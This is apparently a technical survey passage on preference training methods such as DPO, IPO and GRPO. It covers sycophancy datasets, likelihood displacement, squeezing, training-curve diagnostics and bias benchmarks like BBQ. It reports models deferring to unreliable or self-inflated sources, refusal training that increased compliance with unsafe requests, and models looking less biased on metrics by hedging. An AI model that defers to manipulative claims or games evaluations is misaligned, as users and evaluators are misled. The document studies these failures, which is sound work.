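A dataset without spurious features can still fail to teach a distinction if none of its labels depend on that distinction. *Resist, Update, Reject* shows this with a problem related to flattery. After the model answers a question, someone asserts the opposite. The model should keep its answer if the person offers only social pressure, switch if the person is a reliable source, and keep it if the source is right no more often than a coin flip.

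Training against flattery often combines pairs that reward holding an answer against pressure with pairs that reward switching when someone gives testimony. The labels don't depend on how reliable the testimony is. The paper varied the weight $w$ of the second kind of pair and measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded correctly in each situation.

| Model | Holds against pressure | Switches for a reliable source | Holds against a useless source |
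|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, rule in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| $w=0$ | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| $w=0.5$ | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| $w=1$ | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| $w=2$ | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Raising $w$ makes the model more likely to accept claims from reliable sources, but also from useless ones. No setting does well on both. The untrained model could partly tell the two apart, and training removed this ability. At $w=0.5$, for instance, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on both kinds of source. A developer who tested only resistance to pressure would see an improvement in every trained model.

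The paper then uses data in which the labels do depend on reliability. Each item contains cues that determine how confident the model should be in its first answer. This confidence, $p$, ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. The model should switch answers only if the source's stated reliability, $r$, exceeds $p$. If $r=0.75$, for example, it should switch when $p=0.7$ but not when $p=0.8$. Since the same reliability calls for different actions on different items, a model can't succeed by memorizing which values of $r$ to trust.

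The 84% accuracy reported earlier for DPO on these pairs is an average over three training runs. As the model's confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the reliability at which it switched rose from about 0.75 to 0.89 on average. That threshold rose only about half as much as the rule requires, and the model was too reluctant to switch when its confidence was low.

The comparison runs help to explain what produced the threshold.

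| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 |
| Untrained, rule in the prompt | 0.72 |
| DPO | 0.85 |
| DPO, switch and hold examples on different items | 0.80 |
| IPO | 0.86 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 0.50 |

IPO worked as well as DPO, so the exact loss didn't matter much. The model also didn't need to see both actions on the same item. For the office question, this suggests that a developer doesn't need to write both an ambiguous and an unambiguous version of every text, as long as the dataset has enough of each.

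The threshold carried over to some new material. Accuracy was 0.86 on newly generated items and 0.81 when sources stated their reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal. It fell to 0.43 for frequency counts, such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". It was 0.66 for values of $r$ missing from training, but those values all lie within 0.05 of one of the confidence levels, so they may also be harder cases. The same method gave an average accuracy of 0.87 on Llama-3.1-8B, though one of the three runs reached only 0.74.

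The trained model relied on the source's own claim about its reliability. When an independent audit contradicted that claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. None of the training labels had depended on an audit. The remedy therefore created a smaller version of the original problem, in which a source could manipulate the model by overstating its own reliability.

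### Checking pairs before training

A developer can find many of these problems before spending anything on training.

1. Write down the rule that should decide between the answers, and make sure the data contains cases on both sides of it. For the office question, this means texts with and without evidence, and evidence that favours different people.

2. Check a sample of the labels against that rule. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) derived labels for 465 safety pairs from explicit rules, and 65 of them came out the opposite way from the original labels. Another language model's reading of the prompts reproduced 409 of the new labels, so a person should look at the disagreements. Mark pairs in which both answers are equally good.

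3. Compare the chosen and rejected answers on length, formatting, hedging, tone and the model that wrote them. Do this separately for each type of prompt. Curci and colleagues point out that a feature can favour the chosen answer in maths and the rejected answer in coding, so that the overall average looks balanced while a model can still exploit both patterns.

4. Train a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers using only features that should not matter, and test it on prompts it has not seen. An AUROC well above 50% means that a shortcut is available. A result near 50% rules out only the features on the list. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to look for others, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. It finds groups of pairs in which a feature is unusually more active on the chosen answers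 than on the rejected ones, or the reverse.

5. Choose a repair that fits the problem. Add prompts with the opposite correct answer if the data covers only one side of the rule, ties if an irrelevant feature predicts the label, and answers from more models if the writer gives the label away. Then repeat the comparison and the classifier test, because rewriting answers can introduce a new difference in style.

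6. Before training, set aside some pairs in which the suspected shortcut points to the wrong answer, such as short correct answers against long wrong ones. Ordinary held-out pairs share the training data's biases, so a model that has learned only the shortcut can still do well on them.

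## Reading the training curves

During DPO, the loss almost always falls and the margin grows. Neither curve shows whether the model writes fewer unwanted answers, because different changes in its probabilities can produce the same margin.

### What to log

A typical DPO log contains the margin and the pair accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a margin above zero. Separate log-probability curves for the chosen and rejected answers are worth adding, as are samples of the model's own answers to a fixed set of prompts.

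| Quantity | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Margin | Both answers are losing probability to a third |
| Pair accuracy | The model still prefers the rejected answer |
| Chosen log-probability | The answer is more likely than before but still too rare to appear |
| Rejected log-probability | Other wordings of the same answer are as common as ever |
| Free generation | Failures too rare for the sample, or mistakes in scoring it |

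*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* shows why the separate curves matter by training GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Passes through the data | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The chosen answers lost 61 log units over 1,000 passes, so a typical one became more than $10^{26}$ times less likely, even though the margin grew elevenfold and looked excellent. Nobody would normally train for that long, but the chosen answers had already lost 33 units after 100 passes.

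The margin can also depend on how the developer measures it. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on compressed 4-bit weights and got a final margin of about 7, but the margin was about 3 on the uncompressed model. Measurements of free generation can mislead too. Partway through Yuan's training, the model's accuracy at extracting details from company filings appeared to fall to 62% when it was really 99%, because the model had started writing "1" where the scoring program expected "Item 1".

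A wide margin is a poor basis for choosing between finished models. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models at many values of $\beta$. For LLaMA-2-7B, the runs with larger margins tended to do worse on logic problems, with a correlation of −0.91. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that handle customer requests. The best guide to which checkpoint to keep was whether it made the chosen answers more likely than the reference model did; margin and pair accuracy were less informative.

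### How the chosen answer can lose

An example with three answers and two features is enough to reproduce likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen answer falls while the margin grows. In this version of the office question, one feature is whether an answer is short, and the other is how far it departs from the stereotype. The third answer is a long speech about why the wheelchair user must be more productive.

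| Answer | Features | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot tell" (chosen) | (1, 1) | 0.40 | +1 | 0.20 |
| "The jogger" (rejected) | (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Speech for the wheelchair user | (0, 3) | 0.20 | +3 | 0.73 |

DPO moves the feature weights along the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, which is $(1,1)-(1,0)=(0,1)$. A step of length 1 adds 1 to the weight of the second feature, so each answer's score rises by its value on that feature. Multiplying the starting probabilities by $e^1$, $e^0$ and $e^3$ gives 1.09, 0.40 and 4.02. Dividing these by their sum, 5.50, gives the probabilities in the last column.

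The chosen and rejected answers started out equally likely, and the chosen one is now 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. At $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.64, and pair accuracy is 100%. But the chosen answer is only half as likely as it was before training, and the model now gives the speech almost three times out of four.

An answer gains probability only if it has more of the promoted feature than the model's average answer. At the start, the average for the second feature is $0.4\times1+0.4\times0+0.2\times3=1.0$. The chosen answer, "cannot tell", has the same value, so its probability does not change in the first instant of training. As the speech becomes more common, the average rises above 1 and the chosen answer starts to lose probability.

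*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named likelihood displacement and showed that it can happen in real models trained on a single prompt. Each prompt presented a statement for the model to agree or disagree with in one word. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred words, then used DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

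| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen word's probability | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

In the last row, the model mostly switched to other spellings of the same answer, which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. They call displacement catastrophic when the answers that gain probability are much worse than the chosen one, as when training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" makes it say "Yes".

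Their explanation has the same structure as the office example. If training changes only the internal vector for the prompt, each word's output weights act as its features. Apart from a term that all words share, the log-probability of a word $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$$

where $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the output weights of the chosen and rejected words. "No" and "Never" have much of their meaning in common, so subtracting one from the other can remove most of what makes them negative. The direction that remains may have little to do with "No" and may even favour "Yes".

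### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested displacement on a safety task. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were preferred. When both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

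After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals on new prompts fell by similar amounts. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. As with "No" and "Never", the lost probability went to answers of the opposite kind, which here were compliant ones.

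To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $a$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of the chosen answer, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=a\cdot b-a\cdot a$$

A higher score means a greater risk of displacement. For example, if $a=(2,1)$, a rejected answer with $b=(0,2)$ scores $2-5=-3$, while a more similar one with $b=(2,0)$ scores $4-5=-1$. Doubling the second answer's length might make $b=(4,0)$ and raise its score to 3, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version for filtering.

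They checked the score by training three models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict this drop, so a developer can't find the risky pairs just by looking for similar wording.

In the refusal experiment, training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. High-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either type alone reproduced the failure. This suggests that a developer working on the office question should avoid pairs of two slightly different "cannot tell" answers, unless they are deliberate ties with random labels.

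### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, a paper first posted in 2024, identified another way for DPO to move probability to the wrong place. When two long answers diverge, they no longer share a context, so at most positions in the rejected answer only the downward push applies. With free scores, a downward push of size 1 on token $r$ reverses the signs of an imitation step:

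$$\Delta s(r)=-(1-\pi(r)),\qquad \Delta s(y)=+\pi(y)\ \text{ for every other token}$$

The other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. The table shows the effect of one push on an unlikely token, D, and of one push on the most likely token, A.

| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
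| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.10 because B and C also lose probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. After three such pushes, A has a probability of 0.95. Pushing down A instead spreads probability over the alternatives.

This can make an unwanted pattern worse. Suppose the rejected answers to the office question are crude insults written by another model, while the model in training almost never produces such insults and usually answers "the jogger". Lowering the probability of the insults could then make "the jogger" more common.

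Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs and tracked many alternative answers to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and all the alternatives became less likely. The probability shifted to the words the model already considered most likely at each position. The log-probability of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why some models start repeating phrases after long DPO training.

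The same experiment offers some support for the popular explanation of preference training. The probability of rephrased rejected answers fell faster than that of rephrased chosen answers, although neither had appeared in training. Training therefore also lowered the probability of wordings similar to the rejected answers, but by less than it lowered the probability of the rejected answers themselves.

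### When the chosen answer falls

Later work connects displacement and squeezing to the balance between the two halves of the loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, write the update for any loss of this type as a sum of two gradients. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and $d_w$ and $d_l$ the weights that the loss gives them. With very small steps,

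$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=d_w\,\|s_w\|^2-d_l\,(s_w\cdot s_l)$$

The first term raises the chosen answer's probability directly, and the second lowers it as a side effect of pushing down the rejected answer. In DPO the two weights are equal, so the chosen answer's probability falls whenever $s_w\cdot s_l$ is greater than $\|s_w\|^2$. The CHES score is the same kind of comparison, but it uses internal vectors instead of gradients.

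When the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, which Chen, Wu and colleagues found to be typical, the chosen answer holds steady or rises and the rejected one holds steady or falls if

$$\frac{s_w\cdot s_l}{\|s_w\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{\|s_l\|^2}{s_w\cdot s_l}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it, both answers lose probability. Above it, both gain.

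In the office example with the speech, the lower limit starts at exactly 1, so the chosen answer's probability doesn't change at first. After the step, the band runs from 1.56 to 1.62, so DPO's ratio of 1 is now too low. The band is also very narrow, because the speech has become so common that raising the probability of either short answer requires almost the same change in the weights.

The margin can't show which of these cases applies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* compared several methods on Pythia-410M, a small language model, using HH-RLHF. It measured changes in log-probability for the chosen answers and for unrelated answers to the same prompts. The margins in the table are differences in log units, without $\beta$.

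| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the scores towards fixed targets, and gated DPO weakens the downward push on rejected answers that are already unlikely. IPO and gated DPO reached the same margin, but IPO reduced the probability of unrelated answers much more.

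The severity of the problem also depends on the model. With ordinary DPO on the same data, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. A training recipe that worked on one model may therefore not be safe on another.

### Better scores, same answers

A model can also learn to score its training pairs better without changing what it writes. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the trained model gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. It is stricter than pair accuracy, which only requires the model to have moved towards the chosen answer.

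Popular preference-trained models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most of the common datasets. On one dataset, four such models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after correcting for length. The correction matters because people often prefer long answers, which have low probabilities, so low ranking accuracy isn't always a fault.

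The researchers also trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and examined a sample of the training pairs. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in the margin came from pairs that were already ranked correctly.

If the reference model makes the rejected answer $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, DPO reverses the order only when the loss on that pair falls to

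$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For the office pair, where the reference model's odds were six to one, $c=\log6$ and the loss has to fall to 0.61 at $\beta=0.1$. Between two long answers, the gap can easily be 50 log units, and the loss would have to fall to 0.007. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this as a negative target for the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities and proposes raising the target so it can't be negative.

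A model can become more accurate at ranking answers while its own answers get worse. In the Pythia experiments, ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's answers, as judged by GPT-4, improved together at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving, but the judged quality fell.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, an October 2026 report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, gives the clearest recent case of scores improving without any change in behaviour. It describes three attempts to use DPO to stop two generations of the model from complying with harmful requests.

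1. They took pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset. Training over-optimized on these pairs without making the model safer.

2. They paired good refusals with harmful answers that the model had actually given. The first round, with 24 training steps, barely changed anything. The second, with 153 steps, was the run mentioned earlier, with near-perfect training scores. After it, the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

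3. They used about 28,000 pairs from other developers on the newer model, again without success.

Displacement doesn't explain the second attempt, because the log shows a reward of +0.85 for the chosen answers. If that figure includes $\beta=0.1$, as such logs normally do, a typical refusal became about 4,900 times as likely. But over a refusal of 20 tokens, that averages only a factor of 1.5 per token. If the first word of a refusal had a probability of 2%, that probability might rise to 3%, and the model would still usually start by complying. The Manacá team gives a similar explanation, that the margin compares two complete sequences while behaviour depends on the model's first choice of words.

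Imitation worked much better. The developers trained the newer model on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. It refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, compared with about 1–3% before. The imitation data differed from the DPO pairs, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods. But it does show that the model could learn to refuse, and that its failure to learn this from DPO wasn't visible in the training curves.

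### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest protection against displacement is to add an imitation loss on the chosen answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. In the example with the speech, this term would raise the weight of the first feature, which the two short answers have and the speech lacks. If that weight rose by 3 while the second still rose by 1, the probabilities would be 0.64 for "cannot tell", 0.24 for "the jogger" and 0.12 for the speech. The margin would be exactly the same as before.

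In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. Keeping some imitation also gave better results in the code-completion and medical experiments described earlier.

A model can lose accuracy even when the chosen curve stays steady. Yuan used a likelihood term with $\lambda=0.5$ and measured probabilities per token. The chosen answers stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. In free generation, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on extracting details from filings and by 3.5 points on writing tool calls. It fell by 30 points on choosing one of five labels for a query, a task that the preference data did not cover. Yuan did not train a model without the likelihood term, so it's unclear how much the term reduced or added to the damage.

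The other drawback is that the model copies the chosen answers' length and style. DPO-Positive limits this by adding a penalty only when a chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

### Limiting the push on rejected answers

Another group of methods limits how far training pushes the rejected answer down. IPO does this indirectly by setting a target for the margin. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), DPO's margin reached 465 on a dataset of maths problems, while IPO's ended at 0.4. But displacement doesn't require a large margin, and Razin and colleagues also found it with IPO.

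Gating acts on the rejected answer directly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(p-0.10)\big)$$

where $p$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The factor is almost 1 at $p=0.30$, one half at 0.10 and only 0.02 at 0.02. In a test on 30 prompts, judge models preferred the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, which is too small a sample to settle whether they write better answers.

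Training on pairs has the greatest advantage over imitation when the bad answer is already rare, but gating weakens the push against it in that case. That may be the right trade-off for a merely clumsy answer, but not for dangerous instructions, which should become as rare as possible.

Reward calibration, a method from Chen, Wu and colleagues, instead adjusts the balance between the two halves during training. It sets $d_w/d_l$ to $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, the middle of the disentanglement band on a log scale. To save time, it estimates the gradients from the output layer or the last trainable layers. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average benchmark score from 24.3 to 36.4 and increased training time from about 11 to 11.4 hours. Most of the other methods already scored about 36 without calibration, so calibration seems to have prevented a collapse more than it added ability. On Qwen2.5-7B,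 DPO gained only half a point.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence underlying the DPO loss with divergences that don't drive the probabilities of both answers to zero.

There is little evidence so far that a new loss reliably makes a better model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 DPO variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. The best variant, ORPO, scored 53.9%, against 49.8% for ordinary DPO. With so few runs, the test could have missed modest improvements. It also measured task accuracy, not how often the models produced unwanted answers.

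### Changing the pairs

On-policy pairs, whose answers come from the model being trained, reduce squeezing because the model is fairly likely to write their rejected answers. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation with four prompts and ten possible answers. When both answers in a pair started at a probability of 0.12, as on-policy answers might, the best answer peaked at about 0.6 and little probability went to answers outside the pairs. The results were worse when one or both answers started at 0.02.

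The developer has to pay for generating and labelling these answers, and the answers become less representative as the model changes. On-policy pairs also don't prevent displacement, which occurred in the refusal experiment even though its pairs were on-policy. A model that usually refuses will often produce two refusals, and one that rarely shows the unwanted pattern will seldom produce an example of it.

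Ren and Sutherland suggest a way to keep using off-policy pairs, whose answers come from a source other than the model being trained. They first train the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers above those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. *Gradient-Gated DPO* did not reproduce the benefit in its training curves, where the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 12.2 with this method and 11.9 without it. The method also trains the model to write the answers that the developer wants to remove, which is risky if the later DPO stage doesn't suppress them enough.

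Filtering by the CHES score takes only one pass through the data to compute the internal vectors, but it can discard most of the pairs. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the fall in refusals only when it kept 15% of the pairs or fewer. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and proposes MixDPO, which keeps them and uses their difficulty in ordering the training data. On UltraFeedback with LLaMA-3-8B, MixDPO beat both DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term. That test measured general answer quality, so filtering may still be better for datasets with many pairs of near-identical refusals.

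### Stopping early

In Yan and colleagues' simulation, the chosen answers became more likely at first and only later lost probability to answers outside the pairs. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar curve for a model that handles images and text: the chosen answers' scores rose briefly, then fell markedly after step 1,000. If a run has this shape, stopping near the peak of the chosen curve avoids much of the displacement without extra computation.

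Not every run has such a peak. In the example with the speech, the chosen answer's probability never rises. In Yuan's runs, most of the drop in performance on the labelling task occurred while the margin was between 1 and 3, well before it reached its final value of about 7. Stopping early can also lose some of the benefit of the rejected answers, which helped on some new prompts only late in training in the endpoint-probing experiments.

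Pollanen found that training at a high $\beta$ caused losses in ability that persisted after $\beta$ was reduced, so returning to gentler settings may not undo the damage. Developers should therefore save checkpoints often and generate answers from each one, so they have an undamaged model to go back to.

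## Measuring whether unwanted answers become rarer

To measure directly whether preference training has made an unwanted answer rarer, a developer can give the model the same prompts before and after training and count how often it gives that answer. The rarer the unwanted answer is to begin with, the more answers the developer needs to detect the same proportional drop. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% requires about 40 independent answers from each version of the model, while a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300.

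### Supplied sentences and written answers

Counting unwanted answers requires a person or a judge model to read every answer, so researchers often use a test that needs neither. They write two sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as "The jogger is the productive one" and "The wheelchair user is the productive one", and compare the probabilities that the model gives them. This test can detect changes in the probability of sentences that the model almost never writes.

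But the comparison measures only the relative probability of the two wordings. Suppose training raises the probability of the stereotyped sentence from 0.0006 to 0.002, and that of the other sentence from 0.0001 to 0.002. The comparison would then show no preference between them, even though the stereotyped sentence is more than three times as likely as before.

Judging written answers avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the judge's criteria. A toxicity classifier will give a good score to a model that changes the subject, and a sentiment classifier may penalize a sympathetic account of discrimination.

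### Telling less bias from more hedging

BBQ's multiple-choice format makes judging easy, and comparing its ambiguous questions with its disambiguated ones, whose text contains the answer, shows whether a model merely hedges more. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* uses two scores for each kind, adapted from a Korean version of BBQ. For $n_a$ ambiguous questions, they are

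$$\text{Acc}_a=\frac{n_{\text{unknown}}}{n_a},\qquad \text{Bias}_a=\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}-n_{\text{reversed}}}{n_a}$$

where the numerators count the model's "cannot tell", stereotyped and reversed answers. In the disambiguated questions, the evidence supports the stereotyped answer in $n_s$ cases and the reversed one in $n_c$ cases. If the model gets $k_s$ and $k_c$ of these right, the scores are

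$$\text{Acc}_d=\frac{k_s+k_c}{n_s+n_c},\qquad \text{Bias}_d=\frac{k_s}{n_s}-\frac{k_c}{n_c}$$

A bias score of 0 means the model errs equally in both directions, and a positive score means it leans towards the stereotype. The next table applies the formulas to a made-up model before training and to two possible results of training, with 100 questions of each kind.

| | Before | Less biased | More hedging |
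|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot tell" / stereotyped / reversed | 30 / 50 / 20 | 80 / 11 / 9 | 80 / 14 / 6 |
| Right when the evidence fits the stereotype | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right when it contradicts the stereotype | 35 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| $\text{Acc}_a$ | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $\text{Bias}_a$ | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| $\text{Acc}_d$ | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| $\text{Bias}_d$ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

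Both trained models look much better than the original on the ambiguous questions. But on the disambiguated questions, where the text contains the answer, the hedging model has become nearly useless, and it leans towards the stereotype as much as before.

Hedging automatically lowers $\text{Bias}_a$, because the score cannot exceed $1-\text{Acc}_a$. Dividing by $1-\text{Acc}_a$ removes this effect and gives the bias among answers that name a person. This is 0.43 before training, 0.10 for the less biased model and 0.40 for the hedging one. Accuracy also matters, because a model that chose between the two people at random would have a bias score of 0 but never answer an ambiguous question correctly.

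### Pairs built against a bias

In 2024, Ahmed Allam introduced BiasDPO, an early set of preference pairs aimed at social bias. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) describe it in *BiasGRPO* as 1,145 questions about race, gender and religion, each with a favourable and an unfavourable answer, and say that Allam got the best results with the IPO loss. In one pair of this kind, the prompt asks whether "he" or "she" belongs in a sentence about a nurse. The favourable answer is that the text doesn't determine the pronoun, and the unfavourable answer is "she", on the grounds that nurses are usually women.

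Reddy and colleagues used language models to extend this set to 10,000 pairs on 11 topics. They added 10,000 openings of social media comments, each with a constructive and an unhelpful continuation, and 999 ambiguous questions for which the chosen answer was always "Can't be determined". They then compared three ways of training Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with no earlier preference training. IPO used the fixed pairs, while PPO and GRPO used only the prompts and a small reward model that scores text from 0 (very biased) to 1 (unbiased).

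With GRPO, the model writes four answers to each prompt, and training raises or lowers each one according to

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score. If the four scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the results are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. All four answers may be biased, but training still moves the model towards the least biased one.

| Phi-2 | Untrained | Fixed pairs | PPO | GRPO |
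|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, prompts about social groups (BOLD) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy, ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

Training on the fixed pairs cut average toxicity by 24% on the first test and 17% on the second, and GRPO cut it further on both. The BBQ results are much weaker. Even the GRPO model scored below the 33% or so expected from picking one of three options at random. On Llama 3.2 3B, all three methods lowered BBQ accuracy by 0.04 to 1.5 points, GRPO the most. The researchers suspect that 999 ambiguous questions were too few for that model to learn from.

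The comparison also favours GRPO in ways unrelated to the algorithm. The reward model was trained partly on BBQ sentences, which the fixed pairs did not include, and all three methods used the same learning rate, although different methods usually need different ones. An online version of DPO also lets the model write its own answers but barely improved on the untrained model, so this feature doesn't explain GRPO's lead. Larger groups of answers helped, and BBQ accuracy reached 37.8% with eight answers per prompt.

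Toxicity fell partly because the GRPO model changed the subject. Given a comment calling the US president a jihadist, it continued with a remark about a friend who had served in the army. Reddy and colleagues reasonably regard this as a safe way to deflect a hateful prompt, but it isn't evidence that the model has fewer stereotypes. They also tested only BBQ's ambiguous questions, so their results can't distinguish less bias from more hedging.

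*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* tests models on both kinds of question. The researchers trained three models with DPO on GenderAlign, a set of 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased response. They then asked the models BBQ's gender questions with and without ten retrieved sentences expressing stereotypes, such as the claim that women can't drive. The table gives bias scores in percentage points before and after DPO.

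| | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, with stereotyped sentences | Disambiguated | Disambiguated, with stereotyped sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 → 6.3 | 24.0 → 21.7 | −3.7 → −3.5 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7 → 3.4 | 14.7 → 10.1 | 1.7 → 0.5 | −0.4 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.4 → −1.8 | 4.6 → 3.3 | −2.4 → −5.1 | 2.7 → −1.0 |

DPO moved every ambiguous score towards zero, by 0.6 to 4.6 points. The disambiguated scores were mixed. Without the retrieved sentences, the 14B model's score went from −2.4 to −5.1. The model was already worse at accepting evidence that fits a stereotype than evidence that contradicts one, and DPO widened that gap. This could be a mild overcorrection.

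Training did little to protect the models from biased material in the prompt. The stereotyped sentences raised Qwen2.5-7B's ambiguous score by 14.0 points before DPO and by 15.4 points after it. In the other two models, the sentences' effect shrank by about a quarter. All three trained models scored further from zero with the sentences than the untrained models did without them. For Qwen2.5-7B, having another model rewrite the retrieved sentences as a neutral summary worked better than DPO and lowered the score from 24.0 to 18.3.

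### A bias that the pairs did not target

Most preference data is meant to make models generally helpful and harmless, and developers may hope that specific biases will shrink too. Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues tested this for harms to transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2025, first posted in 2024). They examined 16 models, made up of two sizes each of Pythia and Llama in four versions: with no further training, with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. They took the preference data from three general datasets, including HH-RLHF.

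For written text, the models continued openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier marked each continuation as positive, neutral or negative towards the person. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models wrote something negative about gender-diverse people than about men and women.

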